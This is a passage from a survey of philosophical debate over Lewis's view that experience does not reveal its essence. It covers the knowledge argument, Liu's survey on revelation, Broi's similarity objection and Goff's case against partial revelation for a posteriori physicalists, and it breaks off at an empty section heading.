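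Suppose instead that she does not know *p* until she leaves, so she does learn a fact. If *p* is true in some of the worlds that the physical facts left open and false in others, materialism is false. If *p* has the same truth value in all of those worlds, she has only come to know it in a new way. Yuri Cath defends a version of this second option for some supporters of the ability hypothesis, but it would not suit Lewis, who listed six ways of missing the point of the knowledge argument. By Stoljar's count, four of the six involve knowledge of this kind.

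Stoljar's defence of Lewis assumes that Mary knew *p* all along. It relies on an ambiguity in "what it is like to see red", which picks out a question when Mary *wonders* what it is like and an experience when she *loves* what it is like. "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can therefore mean that she knows a fact that answers the question, or that she knows the experience itself, somewhat as people know a city. Stoljar argues that Lewis meant the experience, since Lewis wrote that the phrase "what experience E is like" denotes E. Lewis also thought that Mary could already say, in her room, what type of experience she would have on seeing red. On this reading, she gains an ability when she leaves, and the ability counts as knowledge because having it is knowing the experience.

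Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, agree that people can know a quality without knowing any facts about it. One whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell, though a month in Trafalgar Square is not enough to know London. But they deny that this is what Mary learns. In their version, she wears contact lenses that let her see only in black and white until they dissolve on her thirtieth birthday, when she sees the coloured walls she painted long ago. If somebody had mislabelled the paint tins, she might look at a green wall and think "So this is an experience of red!" She would know green by acquaintance but have the wrong answer to the question of what it is like to see red. She would also lack the answer if she looked at a red wall and formed no thought about it. Grzankowski and Tye conclude that she needs a true answer based on her acquaintance with the colour.

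Stoljar could accept these cases and say that they concern the other meaning of the sentence. But his defence has another problem, because knowing an experience does not seem to be an ability. Someone can be fully acquainted with a smell while smelling it and be unable to imagine it a minute later. If knowing the smell consists in encountering it in experience, then it is not the same as being able to imagine it, and an account based on acquaintance would have to replace the ability hypothesis.

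That would not help the Identification Thesis. Grzankowski and Tye hold that when people experience a simple quality, they know it as well as it can be known, yet may not know its essence. To know what makes something the thing it is, one has to know a fact about it. Similarly, someone can be acquainted with the number three without knowing that it is the square root of nine.

### Whether Lewis's theory of knowledge brings identification back

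Schwarz and Stalnaker object more directly, because they try to derive the knowledge that Lewis denies from his own definition of knowledge. In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) says that a person knows that P if and only if P holds in every possibility that her evidence does not eliminate. He adds that we may properly ignore some possibilities, such as far-fetched conspiracies, since otherwise people would know almost nothing.

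A person's evidence eliminates exactly those possibilities in which her experience or memory would be different, whether or not her actual experience and memory are accurate. If a man hallucinates a dagger, his evidence eliminates the possibilities in which he does not have that experience, but not the possibility that there is no dagger.

For the woman with the headache, the objection runs as follows:

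1. Her pain is a firing of C-fibres.
2. Her evidence eliminates every possibility in which her experience does not exactly match her actual experience.
3. An experience exactly matches hers only if it has the same essence, and therefore only if it is a firing of C-fibres.
4. So her C-fibres are firing in every possibility that her evidence leaves open.
5. So she knows that her C-fibres are firing.

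Lewis cannot avoid this conclusion by changing which possibilities the person in pain may ignore. If her C-fibres are firing in all the possibilities that remain, they are firing in any selection from them. Stalnaker therefore concludes that she would know this in even the most sceptical context. As Stoljar notes, this is slightly weaker than the Identification Thesis, since she might know that her C-fibres are firing without knowing that this *is* her pain. But it would still be a discovery in neurophysiology, which Lewis said is not so easy to make.

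A reader suggested to Schwarz, in *Lewis on knowing one's evidence*, that people might know their brain states without recognising that they do, just as they know necessary truths on Lewis's theory. Lewis treats necessarily equivalent statements as expressing the same proposition, so on his theory everybody knows every necessary truth, though often without recognising it in the words used to state it. Schwarz answers that people who know a necessary truth do not rule out anything, because there are no possibilities in which it is false. But there are possibilities in which a person has no brain, and it is much harder to believe that a headache enables people to rule those out. Lewis also seems to deny that people have such knowledge, not merely that they recognise it.

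Stoljar rejects the third step, replying that two experiences can match in functional role even if they differ in essence. Schwarz had considered this solution in 2007 and found it unsatisfactory. If experiences match only when they have the same role, the woman knows for certain that she is in a state with that role. The role consists of causes and effects, so she can rule out possibilities in which there is no causation or in which folk psychology is radically false. That is strange, because Lewis regards folk psychology as an empirical theory. If the role includes typical causes outside the body, she may even be able to rule out that she is a brain in a vat, which would make it far too easy to answer the sceptic.

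Schwarz suggests some ways to reduce these problems. The role might include only a small part of folk psychology, such as that pain is a state people like the woman tend to avoid. It might not be absurd for her to know that much just by being in pain. But a role this small raises Liu's problem for functionalists, because hearing a loud fire alarm can also have that role. If having the same role were enough for a match, the woman's evidence would not eliminate the possibility that she is hearing an alarm and has no headache. So the role has to be rich enough to distinguish pain from other experiences, but not so rich that having a headache teaches her about the typical causes of pain. Stoljar's reply needs a description of such a role, which he does not give. He is not sure that knowing some causal facts in this way would be objectionable, and says that even if it is, Lewis would prefer it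 to knowing the essence of the experience.

The objection concerns whether Lewis is consistent, but a physicalist who rejects the Identification Thesis need not accept his definition of knowledge. There is also a reason to doubt the definition that does not depend on physicalism. Stoljar cites John Hawthorne's example of a person who has a visual experience of 137 red dots. In every possibility where her experience exactly matches this one, she has an experience of 137 red dots. By Lewis's definition, she therefore knows that there are 137 dots in her visual field, even though she has not counted them. A dualist who accepted the definition would have to say the same, so the definition seems to credit people with too much knowledge of their experiences even if those experiences are not physical.

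## Whether ordinary thought says that experience reveals its essence

Lewis's compromise, on which qualia exist but are not quite as people take them to be, makes sense only if people believe that having an experience reveals its essence. If they don't believe this, a materialist can reject revelation without giving up any part of common sense. Stoljar treats Lewis's paper as an example of the "Canberra Plan", a way of doing philosophy that replaces an ordinary notion that conflicts with physicalism with a similar notion that does not. He doubts that the ordinary notion of experience includes revelation, and so argues that no compromise is needed.

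Whether revelation is common sense also matters to dualists. Common sense can be wrong, but if revelation is part of it, dualists can ask physicalists to explain why everybody makes the same mistake. Otherwise, dualists have to argue for revelation from the beginning.

### Revelation and more modest claims

It is easy to confuse revelation with weaker claims about what people know of their experiences. Suppose that a man has an itch in his toe. Stoljar distinguishes three principles, which have these consequences for him:

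- Self-presentation: he is in a position to know that he has an itch.
- Understanding: he knows what an itch is, at least in the everyday sense.
- Revelation: he knows, or is in a position to know, the essence of an itch.

Stoljar has a diamond in his pocket but knows no chemistry. Self-presentation and understanding could both be true even if the man knew no more about itches than Stoljar knows about the diamond. The man may understand the itch only while it lasts, and he may be unable to put that understanding into words.

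Revelation implies understanding, since nobody could know the essence of an itch without knowing what an itch is. But it does not imply self-presentation, because the essence of an itch does not include the fact that a particular person has it. Someone with an itch could in principle know exactly what an itch is without knowing that he has one.

Stoljar thinks revelation combines the principle of understanding with the claim that anyone who understands what an experience is knows its essence, or is in a position to know it. He regards the second claim as the basic doctrine and uses it to help explain an odd footnote in the 1997 paper *Naming the Colours*, where Lewis suggests that revelation may be true of the relation between part and whole. Nobody has an experience of parthood in the way that people have itches. But most people understand what it is for a handle to be part of a cup, and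 it is hard to believe that parthood has a hidden nature which science has yet to discover, so understanding parthood may well be enough for knowing its essence. The dispute about pain is then over whether understanding pain is also enough, or whether pain is like diamonds, which people can understand without knowing their essence.

On another version of the claim, a person who has an experience only has to be in a position to know its essence. He may be ignorant of it now, as long as he would know it if he thought harder or were cleverer. Stoljar finds this version less controversial but also more obscure, because it is hard to say exactly what the conditions for being in that position are. Liu (2021), in *Revelation and the intuition of dualism*, suggests that they include having the kind of mind that can form thoughts about phenomenal properties. She adds that human beings often meet the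 conditions, and that knowing the essence is then not especially difficult.

Stoljar makes two further allowances. The man does not need the concept of an essence, because he only has to know that the itch is F, where F is in fact its essence. He may also know this tacitly, without consciously thinking it. These allowances make the thesis more believable, but the second has a limit. If tacit knowledge could include things that no amount of attention would bring to mind, a person in pain might have tacit knowledge of his nerve fibres, and revelation would no longer conflict with physicalism.

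### Folk psychology and obviousness

Lewis believes revelation must be part of folk psychology "because so many philosophers find it so very obvious". He thinks it seems obvious to them because it is built into the everyday theory of the mind that they share with everyone else.

Stoljar replies that people also ordinarily believe that animals feel pain, and probably that an animal in pain understands what pain is, at least while it hurts. But it seems incredible that common sense credits a suffering fox with knowledge of essences, as if it were "some sort of budding Aquinas". Liu would answer that a fox lacks the kind of mind that could put it in a position to know. This answer protects the weaker version of revelation but not Lewis's own formulation, on which having an experience is enough for actually knowing what its quale is.

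Stoljar also denies that revelation is obvious. He thinks a thesis about necessity and essence can hardly be clear to someone who has not done any philosophy, and plainly not everybody in the discussion takes it for granted. Liu disputes the first point. Psychologists have found that even young children tend to think of things as having hidden essences that make them what they are, so people can have beliefs about essences without having read any metaphysics. This is a good reply to Stoljar's argument, but it shows only that revelation is something people *could* ordinarily believe.

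Even if revelation is obvious, it may not be part of folk psychology. In 1972 Lewis described folk psychology as a collection of platitudes, which are obvious by definition. By 1994 he was comparing it to people's tacit knowledge of their language's grammar. Stoljar points out that the rules of grammar are not obvious to the people who follow them, and that speakers may not follow a rule that seems obvious to them. If folk psychology is like grammar, then asking philosophers which principles strike them as obvious is a poor way to discover its contents. Linguists learn more by asking native speakers whether particular sentences sound right.

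Stoljar's simpler explanation is that people ordinarily accept the principle of understanding and nothing stronger. If that is right, philosophers who find revelation obvious may be confusing it with that principle. This is possible, but some of these philosophers have reason to be careful, since it would suit them better if revelation had no intuitive appeal. Liu quotes the physicalists David Papineau, Brian McLaughlin and Christopher Hill, who all acknowledge that its appeal is strong.

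Stoljar also suspects that Lewis was ambivalent, because in *Naming the Colours* Lewis called a revelation-based solution to a problem about colour "a useless piece of wishful thinking". This is weak evidence, since Lewis was discussing colours, and a belief can be both wishful and extremely common.

### Kripke on heat and pain

As further evidence, Lewis says in a footnote that Saul Kripke seems to rely on the Identification Thesis in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), where Kripke contrasts pain with heat.

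Heat is the motion of molecules, but people first picked it out as whatever causes a certain sensation in them. Causing this sensation is an accidental property of heat. Heat would have existed even without creatures with nerves, and the same sensation might have had a different cause. According to Kripke, people pick out pain by an essential property, "its immediate phenomenological quality", that is, how it feels.

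Lewis understandably reads revelation into this, since if people pick out pain by an essential property, they would seem to know its essence. Stoljar replies that the passage is about how the word "pain" gets its reference, and that Kripke says nothing in it about what anybody knows or understands. One could add to Kripke's point that understanding heat means knowing that it is the cause of a certain sensation, whereas understanding pain means knowing that it is *this* feeling. But Stoljar takes the knowledge about pain to be *de re*, like the householder's knowledge of the burglar in the kitchen. The person knows of a certain property that it is pain, and that property may be the firing of C-fibres, whereas revelation requires her to know *that* pain has a certain essence.

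Lewis might instead have been thinking of Kripke's claim that "pain" is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. Lewis disagreed because he thought "pain" could have referred to a different physical state if that state had played the role of pain. Stoljar does not see why revelation would be needed to settle the dispute, which depends on how people use the word when they describe hypothetical situations.

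Many philosophers also take from Kripke the idea that there is no distinction between appearance and reality for experiences. Iron pyrites can look like gold without being gold, but nothing can feel exactly like pain without being pain. In *Revelation and the Appearance/Reality Distinction*, Liu distinguishes several versions of this idea and singles out one closely connected to revelation. The simplest version is compatible with physicalism. If painfulness is the firing of C-fibres, then C-fibres are firing whenever something feels exactly like pain, but it does not follow that the person can tell that they are.

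### The two-dimensional argument

Stoljar builds a better argument from Kripke's ideas. It uses two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning on which one can consider a possible world in two ways.

There are two ways to consider a world in which the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and oceans is some other substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. One can consider it as *actual*, by supposing that it is our world and that chemists are wrong about what the liquid is. In that case, water is XYZ. Or one can consider it as *counterfactual*, as a way things might have been, while holding on to the fact that water is H2O. Then the lakes in that world contain no water, only something that resembles it.

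Lewis defines essence in terms of what holds in every possible world, so his definition now has two readings. The *a-essence* of a thing is a property that it alone has in all worlds considered as actual, and its *c-essence* is a property that it alone has in all worlds considered as counterfactual. Roughly, the a-essence of water is being the watery stuff of our acquaintance, and its c-essence is being H2O. Philosophers who argue about revelation use "essence" to mean c-essence.

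Most people who understand what water is do not know its c-essence, or did not until somebody taught them chemistry. But it is quite plausible that they know its a-essence. Stoljar reads Jackson as holding that to understand water is to know that it is the watery stuff, and thinks that several other philosophers accept something similar as a general account of understanding. If the account is general, it should apply to pain, and so we get the following argument:

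1. Understanding pain consists in knowing that it is F, where F is its a-essence.
2. The a-essence of pain is the same as its c-essence.
3. Therefore, understanding pain consists in knowing that it is F, where F is its c-essence.

The conclusion is a version of revelation, and the second premise comes from Kripke's contrast. On Kripke's approach, we consider a world as actual by imagining that we are in a world where everything seems just as it does here. Every such world contains pain, and the property that pain alone has in all of them is being pain. Being pain is also the property that pain alone has in all worlds considered as counterfactual. So the two essences of pain are the same, unlike the two essences of water or of heat. Cortesi accepts this reasoning and concludes that phenomenal concepts are transparent, meaning that they reveal the whole essence of the properties they refer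 to.

Stoljar is willing to grant the second premise but rejects the first. He thinks Kripke's contrast suggests that understanding pain differs in kind from understanding heat. Even if understanding heat consists in knowing that heat is F, understanding pain consists in knowing *of* F that it is pain, which is *de re* knowledge again.

This does not seem to follow from the contrast alone. Someone could hold that understanding always consists in knowing an a-essence, and that heat and pain differ only because the two essences coincide for pain. This view would account for everything Kripke says. So Stoljar has shown how to accept Kripke's contrast without accepting revelation, but not that the first premise is false.

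A physicalist may do better to question what the conclusion means. The argument provides only one candidate for F, the property of being pain, and nobody disputes that people who understand pain know that it is pain. Liu distinguishes between a predicate that captures an essence and one that merely refers to it. "Having a three-sided closed shape" captures the essence of being triangular, whereas "having whatever shape makes something a triangle" refers to the same property without specifying what it is. If "being pain" only refers to the essence of pain, the two-dimensional argument does not establish revelation in the sense that threatens physicalism. Its defenders have to show that "being pain" captures the essence, which is what they set out to prove.

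### Zombies and perfect actors

The conceivability argument against physicalism is much better known than the argument from revelation. Its first premise is that one can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but differs in what people experience. In the most popular version, the world contains zombies, creatures physically just like human beings but without experiences. The next premise is that if such a world is conceivable, it is possible. Physicalism would then be false, because the physical facts would not fix the facts about experience.

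Perhaps anyone who finds the zombie argument convincing already assumes revelation. If pain could have a hidden physical essence, someone who imagines zombies might be making the same mistake as someone who imagines water without H2O. The argument appeals to many people, so revelation would seem to be part of how they ordinarily think about experience.

Stoljar replies that people can reason deeply about a thing without knowing its essence. If they could not, nobody could reason their way to an essence they did not already know. He also compares the zombie argument with an argument against behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in a certain way. We can conceive of perfect actors, who behave exactly as we do but have different experiences. If they are conceivable, they are possible, and so behaviourism is false. The two arguments have the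 same form, and Stoljar thinks that if one presupposes revelation, so does the other. Followers of Lewis would therefore have to give up the perfect actors argument along with revelation, which hardly anyone who teaches philosophy of mind is prepared to do.

However, the two arguments may need different support to get from conceivability to possibility. Many behaviourists offered their view as an account of what words like "pain" mean. If somebody who understands the word can coherently describe a perfect actor, that account faces a problem, whether or not anyone knows the essence of pain. A posteriori physicalists make no such claim about meaning, so they can agree that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, as they do with water that is not H2O. To rule out this response, the zombie argument needs a further premise about how much people know about the nature of their experiences,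 and revelation would be enough. So a philosopher could consistently accept the argument from perfect actors while believing that the zombie argument depends on revelation. It would still be unclear whether ordinary people who are impressed by the zombie argument assume anything so strong, or just fail to notice the gap between conceivability and possibility.

### What sounds strange to English speakers

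Liu tries to find out what people tacitly believe about experience as a linguist would, from their reactions to sentences. "I know what gold looks like, but I don't know what gold really is" sounds natural. It sounds much odder for someone to say that she knows what an itch feels like but does not know "what the feeling of an itch really is". Similarly, it is natural to ask people who have seen diamonds whether they know what a diamond really is, but odd to ask people who have had toothaches whether they know what the feeling of a toothache really is.

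Liu collected 121 responses from fluent English speakers, who rated such sentences from 1 (not strange) to 7 (very strange):

| Subject of the sentence | Average rating | Share who gave 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2.98 | 26.6% |
| Feeling of an itch | 5.69 | 70.3% |
| Diamonds | 2.20 | 16.6% |
| Feeling of a toothache | 5.11 | 66% |

Liu argues that the sentence about the itch sounds strange because people take "what it really is" to mean the essence of the feeling. The phrase can also mean other things. Liu imagines an Athenian who has listened to Diogenes the Cynic and now thinks that he never knew what the feeling of an itch really was, namely a reminder that human beings are merely animals. He isn't contradicting himself. The sentence sounds contradictory only when it is about the feeling's essence, and Liu thinks the best explanation is that people tacitly accept revelation. To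 them, it is like hearing somebody claim to know that a triangle is a closed shape with three sides but not to know what a triangle really is.

Perhaps people cannot think of a situation in which anyone would say such a thing about an itch, but can easily imagine hearing the sentence about gold in a chemistry lesson. Liu replies that this doesn't explain why people don't imagine hearing the sentence about the itch in a neuroscience lecture, since most of them have heard of neuroscience. She thinks it is because they expect gold, but not feelings, to have a hidden essence. She admits that the sentence might not sound odd to someone who had just been to such a lecture.

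The results are a real difficulty for Stoljar, but he has possible replies. Before the participants rated anything, they read an explanation of why the sentence about the triangle is strange. Liu considers this an advantage because it encouraged them to think about essences. It may also have encouraged them to look for sentences whose second half contradicts the first. The sentence about the itch is more likely than the one about gold to seem contradictory, because "what an itch feels like" and "the feeling of an itch" are nearly the same phrase. A closer comparison would be a sentence about somebody who knows what a piano sounds like but not what the sound of a piano really is. People had to discover that the sound is a vibration of the air, so if that sentence also seemed strange, the wording would probably be responsible.

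Stoljar could also appeal to the principle of understanding. In the everyday sense, a person who knows what an itch feels like knows what the feeling of an itch is. If the participants had this sense in mind, the sentence would have sounded contradictory to them even if they had no opinion about the essence of itches. Liu considers only readings on which the phrase concerns either an essence or a particular inessential fact, such as Diogenes's. So her evidence makes it more likely that revelation is part of ordinary thought, but does not rule out Stoljar's more modest explanation.

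### Why physicalism seems wrong

Liu uses the intuitiveness of revelation to explain what she calls the intuition of dualism, the persistent feeling that experiences cannot be physical. People who learn that water is H2O do not go on asking why it is H2O, but they do keep asking why the experience of pain is the firing of C-fibres after a physicalist tells them that it is. Physicalists feel this too. John Perry, a physicalist, says that identifying the feeling he is aware of with a brain state he has read about "just seems crazy".

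Liu's explanation is that people make an inference without noticing. Someone attends to a feeling, tacitly assumes that she knows its essence, finds nothing physical in what she knows, and concludes that the feeling is not physical. Her reasoning does not depend on which feeling it was, so she concludes that no feelings are physical. Liu compares this person to a fluent reader of Russian, who relies on rules connecting letters with sounds without consciously thinking about them.

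This would explain why arguments do so little to remove the intuition. A philosopher may reject revelation in print and still be influenced by it, just as sceptics about knowledge still talk in everyday life about what they know. The explanation works even if physicalism and revelation don't really conflict, as long as people tacitly treat them as conflicting.

Liu does not claim that revelation is the only source of the intuition, and it is unclear whether it is a source at all. People might first feel, for some other reason, that pain could not be a brain state, and later accept revelation because it justifies that feeling. Liu allows that some people come to accept revelation explicitly in this order. Her survey did not include questions about dualism, so it does not show which belief comes first.

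If she is right, a physicalist who thinks revelation is false can explain why physicalism seems crazy, but then has to explain why people believe revelation. Physicalists have proposed several explanations in which introspection somehow misrepresents experience. In *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, Liu (2020) also points out the simpler possibility that revelation seems true because it is true.

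### The limits of introspection

People are often bad at describing their own experiences. They disagree, for instance, about whether thinking has a feel of its own, and about whether the experience of orange is composed of experiences of red and yellow. Liu (2025), in *Introspection and Revelation*, discusses the worry that introspection is too limited to provide knowledge of essences, and sketches some defenses of revelation.

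Broi (2020), in *Revelation and Phenomenal Relations*, argues against revelation but thinks this worry is not serious. On his formulation, whenever a person experiences a phenomenal property, its essence is "presented" to her, which means she could know all the essential facts about it under ideal conditions. She would have to pay attention, form the right concepts and be free of various biases. People rarely manage all of this, so we should expect them to make mistakes and disagree.

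This defence weakens the claim that revelation is common sense. People may find it obvious that they *do* know what their pain is, but it is much less clear that they have any view about what an ideal observer with perfect concepts would know. The more a defender of revelation relies on ideal conditions, the less she can appeal to its obviousness or to Liu's survey for support.

### Broi's objection from similarity

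Broi thinks that people fail to find things in their experiences that they should find if revelation is true, and that ordinary mistakes do not explain this. His argument concerns relations between phenomenal properties, such as the experience of orange being more like that of red than that of blue, or one sound seeming louder than another. These relations differ from being to the left of something. A red patch could have been anywhere in the visual field and looked just as red, but it could not have been that shade of red without being more like orange than like blue. Broi concludes that something in the essences of the colours must explain the similarity. If revelation is true, a person is presented with this part of the essence whenever she sees one of the colours.

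One possible explanation of the similarity between properties is that they have parts in common. Perhaps orange resembles red because both contain an element of reddishness. This is fairly plausible for mixed colours and some tastes. But for loudness or brightness, each degree would have to contain all the lower ones, and people who look at a bright patch of colour do not seem to find all the dimmer degrees in it. It would also be strange for each degree to contain the lower ones but not the higher ones.

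The other answer is that a colour is a position in a quality space, whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Colours that are close together in this space are similar. But Broi argues that one cannot specify a position without referring to the space it belongs to, just as one cannot explain 85% brightness without mentioning a scale. The arrangement of the other colours would then be part of each colour's essence. If revelation were true, someone who had seen only a single red patch would be in a position to know that there were yellower and bluer colours on either side of it. As Paul Boghossian and David Velleman wrote in 1991 about a similar proposal, "to see one color is, in a sense, to see them all".

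A defender of revelation could say that working out the whole space from one colour is too difficult for people, but Broi is not persuaded. People easily count the guests they see in a room and pick out the notes they hear in a chord. When they see two colours together, they can usually tell at once which is brighter, so whatever makes one brighter must be accessible to them then. Broi sees no reason why it should become inaccessible when one of the colours is taken away.

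One could also deny that the essence of a colour includes its surroundings. On this view, each colour has its own degree of brightness, which a person can know completely without knowing about any other, and when she sees a second colour she can compare the two. Broi objects that this makes the relation between the two degrees a brute fact. He also finds it hard to see why brute relations should hold necessarily, yet it seems necessary that a given colour is brighter than another.

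But perhaps the two degrees taken together are enough to explain the relation. Broi assumes that the relation is a brute fact unless it can be found in the essence of each colour taken separately. He admits that this is controversial, but cannot think of an alternative. Someone who doubts the assumption can keep revelation and accept that nobody learns about blue by looking at red. In *Essence, Revelation, and Physicalism*, Smith (2021) instead proposes a qualified version of revelation meant to block the argument from quality spaces.

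Broi agrees with Lewis that revelation is among people's main assumptions about experience before they do any philosophy. He also notes that similarities are among the facts about colours that people feel surest of. If his argument works, one of these assumptions undermines the other.

### Knowing an experience without knowing truths about it

Broi's objection would also fail if knowing an essence did not involve knowing truths about it. Cortesi defends such a view. He distinguishes the version of revelation about phenomenal concepts from a version about acquaintance, which is people's direct awareness of their experiences. He thinks acquaintance is more basic, and that phenomenal concepts are transparent only because people are first acquainted with their experiences.

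Most philosophers who appeal to acquaintance hold that it causes or justifies knowledge of truths. On the constitutive account, which Cortesi prefers, being acquainted with a pain is itself a kind of knowledge, distinct from knowing that something is the case. He borrows an argument for this from Anna Giustina. Suppose the inhabitants of some planet can introspect but cannot form judgements about their experiences. One of them has been in pain, and another never has. According to Giustina, the first still knows something the second does not, and it cannot be a truth, because neither can form judgements about pain. A sceptic would say that the first has merely had an experience the second has not, and that the example does not show why having it should count as knowledge.

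If the constitutive account is correct, it might be natural to believe revelation even about a fox, which can presumably be acquainted with its pain. But the account makes it harder to show that revelation conflicts with physicalism. Nic Damnjanovic argues that somebody who tastes a peach could know the taste completely by acquaintance without knowing any truths about its nature. In that case, the taster's ignorance of neurophysiology would be no evidence that the taste is not physical. Cortesi still believes that revelation refutes physicalism, because he thinks that acquaintance reveals an experience's essence and gives people transparent concepts of it. The conflict then depends on whether those concepts are transparent, and his main support for the claim that they are is Kripke's contrast between pain and heat.

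In a 2024 special issue of the journal Argumenta, Jacopo Pallagrosi and Cortesi describe the dispute between the causal and constitutive accounts of acquaintance as a stalemate. In the same issue, Arianna Beghetto discusses the claim that phenomenal properties cannot differ from how they appear. Many philosophers regard this claim as irrefutable and use it against illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Beghetto argues that illusionists can reject the claim and are therefore harder to refute than most of their opponents suppose.

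## Goff's argument that physicalists cannot accept even partial revelation

Physicalists who reject revelation still have to say how much people learn about pain by feeling it. On Lewis's view, people gain abilities and some knowledge about themselves, but they do not find out what pain is. A posteriori physicalists usually want to concede more to the dualist. Philip Goff, a critic of physicalism, argues that they cannot. He thinks their theory is false if feeling pain teaches people even part of what pain is, and that it is absurd to say it teaches them nothing about what pain is.

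### Two concepts of one property

A posteriori physicalists seem to have an easy answer to Lewis's problem. The woman with the headache has a phenomenal concept of her pain, and a neurophysiologist has a physical concept of the firing of C-fibres. If both concepts refer to the same property, the woman can think about it without knowing that it is physical, so her ignorance is no evidence that the property is non-physical.

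In *A Posteriori Physicalism and Introspection*, Elpidorou describes the two concepts as isolated from each other, meaning that nobody can define one in terms of the other or work out by reasoning alone that they refer to the same thing.

Physicalists have to explain this isolation in physical terms. Elpidorou suggests, as a rough sketch, that the two concepts might depend on different parts of the brain, so that using one need not activate the other. Lewtas (2014) explains in *What New Wave Materialists Can't Say* that Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin appeal instead to two kinds of imagination. On their view, people imagine a pain by putting themselves in the place of someone who has it, but they imagine a brain state by imagining that they perceive it. Since these faculties work independently, people can imagine the brain state without the pain even if the two are the same thing.

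Brian Loar held that phenomenal concepts are recognitional, meaning that a person who has one can recognise an experience as another of *those*. If her ability to recognise pains responds to a property of her brain, her concept of pain refers to that property, whatever she believes about it.

An obvious objection is that the phenomenal concept of pain seems to refer to pain directly, whereas people who knew nothing about H2O thought of water through its accidental properties, such as filling the lakes, which explains how its essence escaped them. The concept of C-fibres firing also seems to refer directly. Both concepts would then seem to capture the essence of the property, and anyone who had both should be able to tell that they refer to the same thing.

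Loar replied, in a 1997 passage that Elpidorou quotes, that "capture the essence of" has two meanings. It can mean only that a concept refers directly to a property, and to the same property in every possible world. Or it can mean that one can reason from the concept to a theoretical description of the property's internal structure, and back again. Loar thought that the phenomenal concept of pain captures the essence of pain in the first sense but not the second.

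Loar is right that referring directly to a property is not enough for knowing its essence, as an example in Goff's *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism* (2015) shows. Goff imagines trying to guess David's favourite property, which is sphericity. Before David tells him, Goff can already refer to the property as "David's favourite property", and he can stipulate that the phrase refers to it in every possible world. But he does not know what the property is until he can think of it in geometrical terms. The example leaves open how much the phenomenal concept of pain reveals about pain.

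### Four kinds of concept

Goff (2010), in *A Posteriori Physicalists Get Our Phenomenal Concepts Wrong*, classifies concepts by how much they reveal about what they refer to. A concept reveals something, in this sense, if a person can know it just by having the concept and thinking. There are four possibilities, and Lewtas supplies the first three examples:

- A *transparent* concept reveals the whole essence of its object. Anyone with the concept of a circle can know that a circle consists of all the points in a plane at the same distance from a centre.
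- A *translucent* concept reveals part of the essence. The concept of a human heart reveals that a heart pumps blood, but not what kinds of cells it is made of.
- A *mildly opaque* concept reveals none of the essence, but does reveal accidental properties that identify the object. The everyday concept of water is of this kind.
- A *radically opaque* concept does not reveal even that much. Goff imagines waking up two months after a party and wondering whether he will ever meet "that guy" again. He has forgotten the man's name and face, and remembers only meeting him at a party, where he has met many men. He is still thinking about Bob, because he formed an ability to recognise Bob when they met.

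Goff ignores trivial truths, such as that Bob is identical to himself, and he uses Fine's account of essence.

If the phenomenal concept of pain were transparent, the woman with the headache would be in a position to know the whole essence of pain, and the physicalist would face Lewis's problem again. So Goff considers whether the concept could be opaque or translucent.

### Why opacity is hard to accept

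Most a posteriori physicalists seem to treat phenomenal concepts as radically opaque. David Papineau, for example, wrote in 2006 that what connects the simplest concepts to the world lies outside "our a priori grasp". The connection might be a fact about what causes people to use the concepts. According to Goff, this view implies that thinking of pain in terms of how it feels reveals nothing about what it is to feel pain. He believes that stating this clearly is enough to show that it is wrong.

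Katalin Balog tries to sound less extreme by saying that people have "substantial" insight into the nature of their experiences, but she adds that this insight tells them nothing about the metaphysical nature of experience. Goff replies that, whatever Balog means by "substantial", such insight does not include knowing what pain is.

More broadly, Goff complains that a posteriori physicalists lose what made their theory attractive. Lewis and David Armstrong departed from common sense by holding that people can think about pain only in terms of its causal role. A posteriori physicalists said that people can also think about it in terms of how it feels, as dualists had always insisted. Goff thinks that if thinking about pain in this way reveals nothing about it, a posteriori physicalists have departed from common sense just as radically as Lewis and Armstrong did.

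This is a serious problem for physicalists who claim to have common sense on their side, but a physicalist could accept the result, as Lewis accepted that having a pain does not tell people what it is. Elpidorou is not sure that being counterintuitive makes a view of phenomenal concepts false, though he advises physicalists to avoid this one. Physicalists may also be able to keep Loar's approach without the opacity. Díaz León (2016), in *Phenomenal concepts*, defends a version of the recognitional account on which phenomenal concepts reveal something about experiences.

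Mild opacity has a different problem. If the woman thinks of pain by way of an accidental property, the obvious candidate is how pain feels. But then something could feel exactly like pain without being pain, which Kripke denied. Using the word "pain" for a state that need not hurt would not help, because Goff could ask the same question about the feeling itself.

Elpidorou borrows a further objection from Stoljar, that a physicalist willing to revise the ordinary concept of pain this much has little reason left to resist defining pain by its causal role. Lewis would not have minded this, since on Goff's reading he held that one of our concepts of pain is mildly opaque, picking out a brain state by a role that the state has only accidentally. But people become a posteriori physicalists largely because they don't believe such definitions.

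### The argument against translucency

The remaining option is partial revelation, on which feeling pain reveals part of what pain is and the rest is left to neuroscience. This sounds like a sensible compromise. Goff's argument against it, which I give here in a slightly simplified version of Elpidorou's reconstruction, runs as follows:

1. If the phenomenal concept of pain is translucent, it reveals some aspect of painfulness.
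2. If painfulness is a physical property, every aspect of it is physical.
3. So if painfulness is physical and the concept is translucent, the concept reveals that painfulness has a physical aspect.
4. The concept does not reveal that painfulness has a physical aspect.
5. So either painfulness is not physical or the concept is not translucent.

Suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres and D-fibres together, and that feeling pain reveals only the part about C-fibres. The woman would not know everything about what pain is, but she would know that it is at least partly physical, and so would still have made a discovery in neurophysiology. Partial revelation therefore seems no better for the physicalist than full revelation. An a posteriori physicalist cannot reply that the phenomenal concept of pain reveals something physical, because one could then reason from the feeling to something physical,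 and phenomenal concepts would not be isolated from physical ones. The same problem arises if pain is a functional state, since a posteriori physicalists think phenomenal concepts are isolated from functional concepts too.

A weak point in the argument is its move from the claim that the revealed aspect is physical to the claim that the concept reveals it *as* physical. Kelly Trogdon and Elpidorou have both replied, Elpidorou mainly by distinguishing two senses of "physical".

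Goff argues against the view that people learn about a physical aspect of pain without learning that it is physical. Physicalists generally believe that science can reveal the whole nature of a brain state. If so, the physical concept of the state also reveals the aspect that people know by feeling pain, and describes it in physical terms. People would then have two ways of knowing what that aspect is, but could not reason from one to the other. Lewtas similarly argues that partial revelation helps the physicalist only if a single nature can be known completely in two unconnected ways.

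### Knowing one nature in two ways

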